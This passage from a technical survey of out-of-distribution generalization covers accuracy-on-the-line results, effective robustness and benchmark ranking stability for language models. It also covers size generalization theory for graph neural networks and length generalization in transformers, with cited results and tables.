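| CIFAR-10 | A replicated test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The replicated test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
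| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, changing a model's settings or using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved models along the line but not off it. Older theory had not suggested such a regular relationship. It limits the difference between ID and OOD accuracy to some measure of the distance between the two distributions, so it gives a precise forecast only when the two accuracies are almost equal. In these experiments, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy even though the two differed a great deal.

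The fit for wildlife models without pretraining is much weaker than the rest, and Miller and colleagues report other exceptions. On tumour slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Later research found cases where the trend reverses, and overall results sometimes hide the reversal. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a test set with an upward trend overall can contain large groups of images with a downward one.

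### Effective robustness

The line also gives a way to tell whether a model copes unusually well with a shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the ID accuracy of model $f$. They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The invented line above predicts 63% for the first and 78% for the second. The first therefore has an effective robustness of about +12 points and the second of about −2, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data.

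High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that random guessing can lift a model above the line. If a ten-class model has accuracies of 90% on familiar data and 78% on new data, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers them to 50% and 44%. The line predicts 31% on new data for a model at 50% on familiar data, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of +13 points. Taori and colleagues found a less artificial case among models trained on images altered to mislead them. These models averaged 6.7 points above the line on video frames, but for one common design the training had lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

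One study compared 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to increase robustness. On new datasets of unaltered images, most of these techniques gave no effective robustness, meaning they did not raise accuracy above the line that predicts it from accuracy on familiar data. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which were up to about 2 percentage points above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that models trained on images and captions from the web were even further above the line.

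### A case where the line can be derived

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical setting that produces a line. It has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by its weight in $\theta$, adds the results and predicts +1 if the total is positive.

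For an input of class +1, the total $\theta \cdot x$ has mean $\theta \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. Class −1 is the mirror image, so overall

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, add a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the noise by $\gamma$. (This $\beta$ is a number, unrelated to the baseline above.) Putting the new mean and noise into the same formula gives

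$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers because it depends on how closely the random step aligns with each one's weights. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should reach about 82% OOD accuracy. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 0.5, the theorem implies that, with 95% probability, the error of this prediction is below about 4 points for $d = 100$ and about 0.1 points for $d = 100{,}000$.

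The trend depends on the assumption that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. Someone who chose $\Delta$ after inspecting the classifiers could ruin the trend. Something similar happened with ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that a ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so the plot has a sharp bend. Pretraining can also break the assumption, but in a helpful way, if the extra data contain information about the shift.

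The noise must also keep the same relative strength in each direction. If it was stronger in some directions than in others during training, and the shift adds the same amount in all directions, it may harm two classifiers with equal ID accuracy unequally because they rely on different directions. Miller and colleagues checked this on real images. The fit for CIFAR-10 models had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions, and 0.93 when it varied across directions in the way the images themselves do. The restriction to linear classifiers seems to matter less, since nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation.

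This derivation always gives a line through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so it can't explain an intercept like the −0.5 in the worked example. An earlier model from Recht and colleagues can explain such an intercept. It gives each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the accuracy is $\Phi\big((s-m)/\sqrt{v+1}\big)$. A new test set with a higher $m$ and the same $v$ lowers the probit of every classifier's accuracy by the same amount, so the classifiers fall on a line with slope 1 and a negative intercept. The model relies on the strong assumption that the same images are hard for all classifiers and that classifiers differ only in overall skill.

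### Tests on language models

That assumption is more doubtful for language models, because their developers train them on different and often undisclosed text. The ranking changes little when only the wording of the questions changes. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of almost every question. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. This is close to the ImageNet result, but the models' average accuracy ranged from chance to 87%, and models that differ so much in accuracy seldom change places.

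*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports a similar test on 23 models. The ranking was again stable on MMLU but changed noticeably more on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about passages, and on the medical benchmark AMEGA. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, whereas on ImageNet the better models had lost less.

Developers often track loss instead of accuracy. Loss measures how improbable the model found the correct text, so lower is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on different datasets across more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The loss $L_y$ on one dataset followed the loss $L_x$ on another along a curve:

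$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses achievable on each dataset with a given training text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted. The curve depended on the training text, but hardly at all on model size, training settings or even architecture. The table compares a transformer (Llama) with a different type of model (Mamba), each with about 420 million parameters.

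| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models perform equally well on general text but very differently on the test questions. A curve fitted to models trained on one collection of text would therefore give a poor forecast for a model trained on another. Even a good forecast of loss may be of little use for predicting accuracy. On one set of science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

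Within a family of similar models, it is still hard to find a better predictor than ID loss. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the geometry of a model's internal vectors helps predict its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case program code. Once ID loss was taken into account, no geometric measure raised $R^2$ by more than 0.02.

Models trained on different data can have different strengths, and then they can't be ranked on a single scale of skill. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open models on 128 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model scored 96.1% on familiar data and the largest OLMo2 model 98.0%. On sentences from science questions, OPT scored 76.8%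 and OLMo2 60.7%. On pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, OLMo2 scored 69.6% and OPT 49.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through fine-tuning and measured how far its OOD accuracy was above or below what its ID accuracy would predict, a quantity much like effective robustness. A model that did better than expected on one dataset might do better or worse than expected on another, with no consistent pattern across models. Effective robustness to one shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

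Rankings agree even less when the task changes. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average $\tau$ of 0.52 between benchmarks, so about a quarter of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to another. They suspected that some models had been trained more on certain tasks. When they fine-tuned every model on the same examples for each benchmark, the average $\tau$ rose to 0.76. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks without using training examples for either.

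These results fit the image experiments, where models whose accuracies fell on the same line had nearly always been trained on the same data. They are less useful to someone who wants to use a language model without further training. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark typically differed by six or seven places from its rank on a practical task.

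### What a fitted line can forecast

Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the ImageNet replication, a fitted line predicts OOD accuracy to within 1 percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on the original training data. If so, developers can fit the line once and then predict the OOD accuracy of every later model of this kind from its ID accuracy alone.

Fitting the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data requires results on the new data from several models of differing accuracy. One labelled set of deployment data is enough, because every model can be tested on it. But anyone who has such a set can also measure the new model's accuracy on it directly. The forecast therefore saves work mainly when the labels are unavailable, for instance because a hospital tested earlier models on private records and published only the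 scores. For some shifts, the rate at which pairs of models agree on unlabelled inputs can replace the labels.

Choosing between models requires less information than forecasting their accuracy. If the line slopes upward, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for deployment, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact slope or intercept. Miller and colleagues found that when one shift follows a line, similar shifts often do too, so a developer might be able to choose by ID accuracy without any labels from the new setting. Better models stayed better on all three ImageNet test sets, even though average accuracy varied by 14 points. The ranking was less stable in the road-traffic forecasts described earlier, where GWNet and STONE changed places within a year on two of the three networks.

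## When a rule learned on small graphs holds on large ones

Two networks can agree on every small graph and still disagree on large ones, because many different rules give the same answers on small graphs. According to the second of the four views, this is why a test score on familiar data can mislead. A model trained on small graphs works on large ones when training selects a rule that is correct at every size. Whether that happens depends on the task, the network's design and the training graphs. Theorists have worked out parts of this dependence in detail for GNNs.

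### What reaches a node in a few rounds

In a GNN with $d$ layers, each node receives only part of the information within $d$ steps of it. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) defines the $d$-pattern to describe exactly that part. A node's 0-pattern is its starting feature, such as the type of atom. Its $d$-pattern consists of its $(d-1)$-pattern and the number of neighbours with each $(d-1)$-pattern. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's number of neighbours, or degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbours.

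In a chain of four nodes, each of the two middle nodes has one neighbour of degree 1 and one of degree 2. A chain of five adds a new 2-pattern, because its central node has two neighbours of degree 2. Longer chains add no others, so training a two-layer GNN on chains of five covers every 2-pattern in a chain of a thousand. The force errors on alkanes levelled off with chain length for much the same reason.

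Nodes with different surroundings can also have the same pattern. In a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. A standard GNN therefore gives all these nodes the same output and can't detect which graph contains triangles.

A $d$-layer GNN always gives the same output for nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Conversely, Yehudai and colleagues prove that for any finite list of $d$-patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with $d+2$ layers produces exactly those outputs. A network can therefore be correct on every pattern it saw in training and still give any answer on new ones.

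### Perfect on small graphs, wrong on large ones

Their main theorem follows from this freedom. Suppose a $d$-layer GNN can solve a task at every size, and every large graph contains at least one node whose $d$-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Then there is another GNN, at most three layers deeper, that is perfect on the small graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the large ones. The construction starts with the correct network and gives each node an extra number, which is 0 if the node's $d$-pattern occurs in the small graphs and 1 if it doesn't. The readout adds up these numbers, and the last layer multiplies the total by a very large constant.

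For tasks with one answer per node, the theorem links the possible error on large graphs to how much the frequencies of patterns differ between small and large graphs. If a set of patterns accounts for less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the nodes in small graphs but 80% of the nodes in large graphs, some network has an error rate below $\epsilon$ on small graphs and 80% on large ones.

A network can count edges correctly on small graphs and still fail on larger ones. In a correct method, each node finds its degree by adding up a 1 from every neighbour, and the network halves the sum of the degrees because that sum counts each edge twice. This works on graphs of every size. A network that instead outputs the degree up to 20 and zero above it matches the correct method on any training set whose nodes all have at most 20 neighbours, but it undercounts the edges of any graph where a node has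 more.

Nobody would build that network on purpose, and a proof that it exists does not mean that training will find it. But Yehudai and colleagues also analyse a case where training almost certainly ends at a wrong rule. They use a single linear layer, for which the prediction on a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges is

$$n\,c + 2m\,w$$

where $c$ is a constant contributed by each node and $w$ is the weight on each neighbour. The right rule has $c = 0$ and $w = 1/2$. Suppose all training graphs have twice as many edges as nodes. Then every pair with $c + 4w = 2$ fits them perfectly, including the three below.

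| $c$ | $w$ | 100 nodes, 200 edges | 1,000 nodes, 2,000 edges | 100 nodes, 500 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 200 | 2,000 | 350 |
| 2/9 | 4/9 | 200 | 2,000 | 467 |

All three rules give the correct answer on a graph ten times larger with the same ratio of edges to nodes, but the two wrong rules fail on a denser graph of the original size. So the failure comes from a change in local structure, which often but not always accompanies a change in size.

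Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. Here it stops at the perfect solution nearest its starting point, which has zero probability of being the right rule. A penalty on large weights may not help either, because the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is the one in the third row. Penalising the sum of absolute values would select the right rule in this example, though not for very sparse graphs. Training on graphs with two different ratios of edges to nodes is more reliable, because only the right rule then fits perfectly. Varying the size of the graphs but not the ratio is not enough. Yehudai and colleagues add that the simple remedy of using two ratios does not carry over to deeper, non-linear networks.

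### Experiments on random and real graphs

An experiment to see what deeper networks learn used random graphs in which each pair of nodes has an edge with probability $p$. A "teacher" GNN with random, fixed weights supplied the correct answers, and a "student" GNN of the same type was trained to reproduce them. The student could therefore represent a solution that is correct for graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 150.

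With $p$ fixed at 0.3, the student's error was effectively zero on new graphs of the training size and grew steadily on larger ones. The average degree is roughly $np$, so it rose from about 14 in training to 45 at 150 nodes. The student transferred far better when $p$ was lowered on larger graphs to keep the average degree constant. In a further test on 100-node graphs, with $p$ varied from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was lowest at $p = 0.15$, where the average degree matches that of the training graphs. Deeper students did worse, as expected if unseen patterns cause the error, because 2-patterns divide nodes into many more kinds than 1-patterns do.

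The theory fits real data less well. Yehudai and colleagues used seven collections of graphs with yes-or-no labels. They trained models on the smallest half of the graphs in each collection and tested them on the largest tenth. Pattern distance in the table is the total variation distance between the distributions of $d$-patterns in small and large graphs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no patterns.

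| Collection | Pattern distance | Accuracy, small graphs | Accuracy, large graphs | Large graphs, with pattern pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| IMDB-Binary (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 67.8% |
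| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 74.8% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 63.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five collections and did not fall on Proteins or D&D. Results varied by several points between runs, so the small rise on Proteins means little. Even allowing for this variation, pattern distance poorly predicts how much accuracy falls. NCI1 and D&D have almost the same distance, yet accuracy fell by about 10 points on NCI1 and rose by 5 on D&D. Unseen patterns can make a model fail, but whether they do also depends on whether the label is related to them.

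The last column gives the result of a remedy that needs large graphs but not their labels. Before learning the real task, the network learns to predict a summary of each node's $d$-pattern, on small and large graphs alike. This recovered about 4 of the 6.5 points lost on average. Other kinds of pretraining, such as filling in hidden node features, left average accuracy on large graphs below that of ordinary training, which suggests that the benefit came from learning about the patterns themselves. (A few labelled large graphs also helped.)

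### How ReLU networks extrapolate

In each round of message passing, small ordinary neural networks compute the messages and the updates. Most use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which is zero when $z$ is negative and equal to $z$ otherwise. A network built from ReLUs is made of finitely many linear pieces, so far enough out in any direction, its output follows a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved for a simplified model of training that a network's predictions start to follow a straight line soon after its inputs leave the training range. For example, a network trained on $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 that continues with the curve's slope at the edge will predict 5 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. They also proved that if the true function is linear and the training examples cover every direction, the network learns it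 correctly everywhere.

This matters for graphs because many algorithms combine a simple linear step with a single non-linear one. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for instance, finds the length of the shortest route from a source to every other node. It starts with distance 0 at the source and a very large number elsewhere, and in each round every node $v$ updates its distance:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,\big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

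Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $u$ ranges over $v$ and its neighbours. After $K$ rounds, each node holds the length of the shortest route with at most $K$ edges.

A GNN that sums its messages has to learn the minimum from examples, and its predictions will be wrong outside the training range, where it extrapolates in a straight line. If the GNN takes the minimum of its messages instead, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear task. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022), a survey, notes that the successful experiments on shortest paths used a design of this kind. Researchers call this matching of network to algorithm algorithmic alignment. The non-linear step can also be built into the inputs or outputs. Similarly, some of the computer-network models described earlier predict how full a queue is and calculate the delay with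 a formula. The training graphs must still be varied enough for the GNN to learn the right linear function.

### A shortest-path rule valid at every size

Alignment makes the right rule easy to represent, but a large network can also use its many spare weights to represent wrong ones. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a suitable training objective can exclude those wrong rules.

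The first result concerns a GNN that has five parameters and takes the minimum of its messages. Its training set consists of eight paths, each with one or two edges. If the error at every node of these paths is below $\epsilon/20$, then on any graph, the network's error on one Bellman–Ford step is at most $\epsilon$ times the true distance, plus $\epsilon$. The guarantee holds because a network this small can compute only one of a few linear formulas, and eight paths are enough to distinguish them, just as two ratios of edges to nodes were enough in the edge-counting example.

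The result for networks of any width relies on a training penalty for every non-zero weight. With $L$ rounds of message passing and small networks of $m$ layers inside each round, $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford need $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights, or 10 when all three numbers are 2. The proof shows that no network with fewer can be accurate on a certain small set of training graphs. A network that reaches the minimum of the penalised objective therefore has no spare non-zero weights with which to treat unfamiliar graphs differently, and it must implement Bellman–Ford. A network that comes close to the minimum has a correspondingly small relative error on every graph.

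Gradient descent can't minimise a count of non-zero weights, so in their experiments they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values. They trained a two-layer GNN on small graphs to carry out two steps of the algorithm, then tested it on random graphs with an average degree of 5. They also ran the same network three times in a row to get six steps. The table gives the average relative error.

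| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02% | 0.36% | 6.17% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.42% | 0.36% | 8.81% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

Even without the penalty, the two-step error did not grow with graph size, so using the minimum already accounted for much of the transfer on these graphs. The penalty mattered most when the network ran repeatedly and on a more varied test set that included fully connected graphs. On that test set, the errors were 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it.

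### Which other algorithms qualify

Wittig and colleagues extend the result to a wide class of algorithms. Their argument requires a measure of distance between graphs under which every possible graph, however large, is close to one of a finite set of training graphs. The outputs of the true rule and the network must also change only gradually with that distance. The network's output on a new graph is then close to its output on the nearest training graph. That output is close to the correct answer for the training graph, which is close to the correct answer for the new graph.

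PageRank, which scores web pages by the scores of the pages linked to them, meets these conditions. Stopping after $K$ rounds leaves an error of at most $\xi^K$, where $\xi$ is a fixed damping factor. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a web of any size. The class also includes the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) if the number of items is bounded. For shortest paths, Wittig and colleagues reduce the training set to $K+1$ paths and use a penalty that works with gradient descent, but the edge lengths in those paths grow exponentially with $K$.

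Other tasks don't meet the conditions, or a standard GNN can't do them at all. A standard GNN can't compute shortest paths unless the input marks the source node. In experiments on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, a version without the mark had errors of 0.84 to 0.99, compared with about 0.003 for a version with it. Finding the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, requires a more expressive type of network.

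The guarantee also doesn't cover the simple task of counting a node's neighbours. When every node is joined to every other, this count, called the degree, rises without limit as nodes are added. If the degree can change only gradually with the distance between graphs, fully connected graphs of different sizes must all lie some way apart, so no finite training set can be close to all of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the linear edge counter generalised perfectly after training on two ratios.

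Adding random labels to the nodes is a common way to make GNNs more expressive, and it lets a GNN approximate any function of graphs of one fixed size. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, prove that for a broad class of these networks, there are functions that no single network can approximate at all graph sizes. No training procedure could therefore make these networks accurate at every size for those functions.

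The positive theorems apply if training reaches a low enough penalised error on training graphs chosen for the purpose. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such an error, although it did in their shortest-path experiments. Outside such well-understood problems, nobody knows in advance which algorithm the model should learn, and users train on whatever graphs they have.

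### More rounds for larger graphs

A fixed number of layers also limits how far information can travel across a graph. In *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, Wang, Luo and Wang (2026) give the example of a ring of $n$ nodes, each with an independent random number. The task is to add up the numbers within $\sqrt{n}$ steps of a node and scale the total. Ten layers are enough on a ring of 100 nodes. On a ring of 10,000, the answer depends on 201 numbers, but ten layers can reach only 21 of them. The network therefore cannot predict about 90% of the variation in the answer, whatever its weights and however much data it is trained on.

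Wang, Luo and Wang respond by training one update rule on small graphs and applying it for more rounds on larger ones. Each extra round of this looped GNN carries information further across the graph without adding weights. But small errors in the rule can build up over the extra rounds, as they did for the shortest-path network without a penalty. The paper therefore also proposes a version that keeps the learned rule fixed and uses some labelled graphs of intermediate size to train a small controller, which adjusts the nodes' states between rounds.

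Not every task needs more rounds of message passing on larger graphs. In PageRank, a node's influence fades with distance, so the same number of rounds is enough as the graph grows. Whether a fixed-depth model will fail on larger graphs depends on how far the relevant information has to travel, and for many tasks we can work out that distance before training.

### Transfer as continuity

The results described so far concern particular algorithms. In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when a model's output on a large input will be close to its output on a similar small one. This requires deciding which inputs of different sizes count as equivalent. For a list of numbers, two natural choices are to treat it as equivalent to the same list with zeros added to the end, or to the same list with every number repeated. Adding zeros preserves the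 sum but changes the mean, while repeating every number doubles the sum but preserves the mean and the maximum.

A model is compatible with such a choice if it gives equivalent inputs the same output. A compatible model extends to a limit space, which contains inputs of every size and the infinite objects they approach. For graphs, the limit object can be a function giving the density of edges between any two regions. If the extended model is also continuous, it gives similar outputs for inputs that are close together in this space, whatever their sizes. Levin and colleagues show that transferability is equivalent to this continuity.

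From it they derive a bound on the difference between a model's average training loss, on $N$ examples of size $n$, and its expected loss on inputs in the limit of infinite size. Leaving out a term that shrinks with $N$, the difference is at most

$$L \,\big(\varepsilon_N + W(\mu, \mu_n)\big)$$

Here $L$ reflects how steeply the loss and the model's output can change, $\varepsilon_N$ falls as examples are added, and $W(\mu, \mu_n)$ measures how far inputs of size $n$ are from the limit. Using larger training inputs can remove this distance, but adding more examples can't.

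The best way to aggregate depends on the task. In one experiment, the networks had to estimate a statistic of the distribution from which a set of points was drawn, and a network that averages over the points did best. In another, they had to find the greatest distance of any point from the origin, and a network that takes the maximum did best. Networks that sum over the points were compatible with neither task. A third experiment asked for the density of triangles around each node of a graph. A message-passing GNN transferred across sizes, as the theory predicts, but it was inaccurate at every size because it can't detect triangles.

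This also helps explain what happens on random graphs with fixed $p$. As these graphs grow, each node stays connected to a 0.3 share of the other nodes, so its number of neighbours rises. A GNN that sums messages depends on that number, so larger graphs produce values outside the range it was trained on. A GNN that divided the sum by the number of nodes would not have this problem. On graphs with a constant average degree, the advantage is reversed, because the average number of neighbours stays the same as the graph grows while the share falls.

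Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, report a success that fits this account. They trained GNNs to estimate each agent's contribution to the flow through a network, using random graphs of 20 to 100 nodes with edge probabilities of at least 0.5. The models also gave accurate estimates on graph sizes they had not trained on, even though node degrees in such graphs rise with size. This may be partly because the contributions were expressed as shares that add up to 1 in every graph.

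### The cost in training examples

Even a model that transfers perfectly across graph sizes has to learn the right rule from a limited number of examples. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, work out how many examples it needs for the guarantee to hold at every size.

They treat a rule as a weighted sum of measurements whose meaning does not depend on size, such as the average of a feature or the frequency of a small subgraph. Each measurement has an order $k$, which reflects how complex an interaction it describes. Learning the weights up to order $k$ from $N$ examples leaves two sources of error:

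$$\text{squared error} \approx B(k) + \frac{q(k)}{N}$$

$B(k)$ is the part of the true rule that lies beyond order $k$, and $q(k)$ is the number of weights to estimate. The usual condition for efficient learning at a single graph size is polynomial source decay, which means that $B(k)$ shrinks like $k^{-\tau}$ for some positive $\tau$.

The trouble lies in $q(k)$. For sets of two numbers there are 51 different measurements of order exactly 100. For sets of a hundred numbers or more there are about 190 million. At any fixed size the count grows as a power of $k$, and the best choice of $k$ makes the error fall as a power of $N$. A guarantee for all sizes has to allow for a count that grows almost exponentially, so $N$ examples suffice only up to an order that is a power of $\log N$. For sets whose elements have $r$ features each, the squared error then falls as

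$$(\log N)^{-\tau (r+1)/r}$$

and for graphs as $(\log N / \log\log N)^{-\tau}$.

For sets of single numbers with $\tau = 1/2$, the error falls as $N^{-1/5}$ when the set size is fixed at two, and as $1/\log N$ when the guarantee covers all sizes. The comparison in numbers of examples starts from the error that 1,000 examples give in each case and ignores constant factors.

| Error, relative to the start | Examples needed, sets of two numbers | Examples needed, all sizes |
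|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 1/4 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 1/8 | 33 million | $10^{24}$ |

In the first case each halving of the error multiplies the number of examples by 32. In the second it squares the number.

Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no architecture or training procedure can do better in the worst case. But under their assumptions, a model's error at every larger size equals its error at the training size, so the rate is slow because a single guarantee must cover every training size, not because the inputs get larger after training. For a developer who always trains at one size, the power law applies instead, although it too becomes very slow for larger inputs, with an exponent of 1/21 for sets of ten numbers.

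The error can again fall quickly under a stronger condition, exponential source decay, in which $B(k)$ shrinks like $e^{-ak^\nu}$. If $\nu$ is above $r/(r+1)$ for sets or above 1 for graphs, the error falls almost as fast as $1/N$, so halving it takes about twice as many examples. Local functions of graphs satisfy a condition of this kind, which is consistent with the good transfer of local tasks in *GraphUniverse*. The shortest-path results don't conflict with the lower bound, which applies to the hardest rules in a very broad class. A GNN built around the minimum operation already has most of the rule built in, and it learns the rest from graphs chosen for that purpose.

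All these rates depend on the assumption that the true rule is the same at every size, with the same weights on the same measurements. Tahmasebi and Weber point out that without some such link between sizes, small inputs would contain no information about large ones. The assumption is safe for shortest paths and for the relation between queues and delays. It is doubtful for a social network in which people behave differently once the group is large. In the Californian road data, the relations between sensors changed within a year even though the network stayed the same size.

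## When a rule learned on short sequences holds on long ones

A transformer trained to count upwards in sequences of up to 60 numbers still counts almost perfectly in sequences of 150. The same kind of model, trained to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, does no better than guessing once the string is five bits longer than those in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) report both results in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. One possible explanation is that a transformer can apply some rules at every length with the same weights, but needs different weights to apply others to longer inputs.

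### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou and colleagues describe the first kind of rule with a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can apply a function to every token separately. It can also select earlier tokens by some condition and take the average, minimum or maximum of their values, as attention can. The language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it may not add or halve position numbers. If a model has learned to halve positions only up to 20, there is no reason to expect it to halve position 50 correctly.

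One conjecture is that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect at familiar lengths is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. The conditions are that a single transformer can solve the task at every length, that a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and that no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

| Task | How a program could solve it | Longer inputs |
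|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Add one to the last number written | Succeeds |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Find the last symbol written in the original and output the one after it | Succeeds |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | Work out the matching position by arithmetic | Fails |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | Update a running answer once per symbol | Fails |
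| Add two decimal numbers | Match up digits by position and pass the carry along | Fails |

The condition on training data matters even for easy tasks. Models trained to count in sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. For addition, the training data need to be chosen more carefully. In a sum of two random numbers, a carry passes through a column only if the digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so the chance of a carry passing through ten given columns in a row is one in ten billion. Random sums therefore give a model almost no training on long carries. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits to remove the position arithmetic and trained on carries of every length, and their models generalised even to sums with the longest possible carries.

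The conjecture is a rule of thumb, and the researchers who proposed it do not claim that the trained weights contain the program. They found no short program for the hard tasks, but this does not prove that none exists.

### A program for brackets

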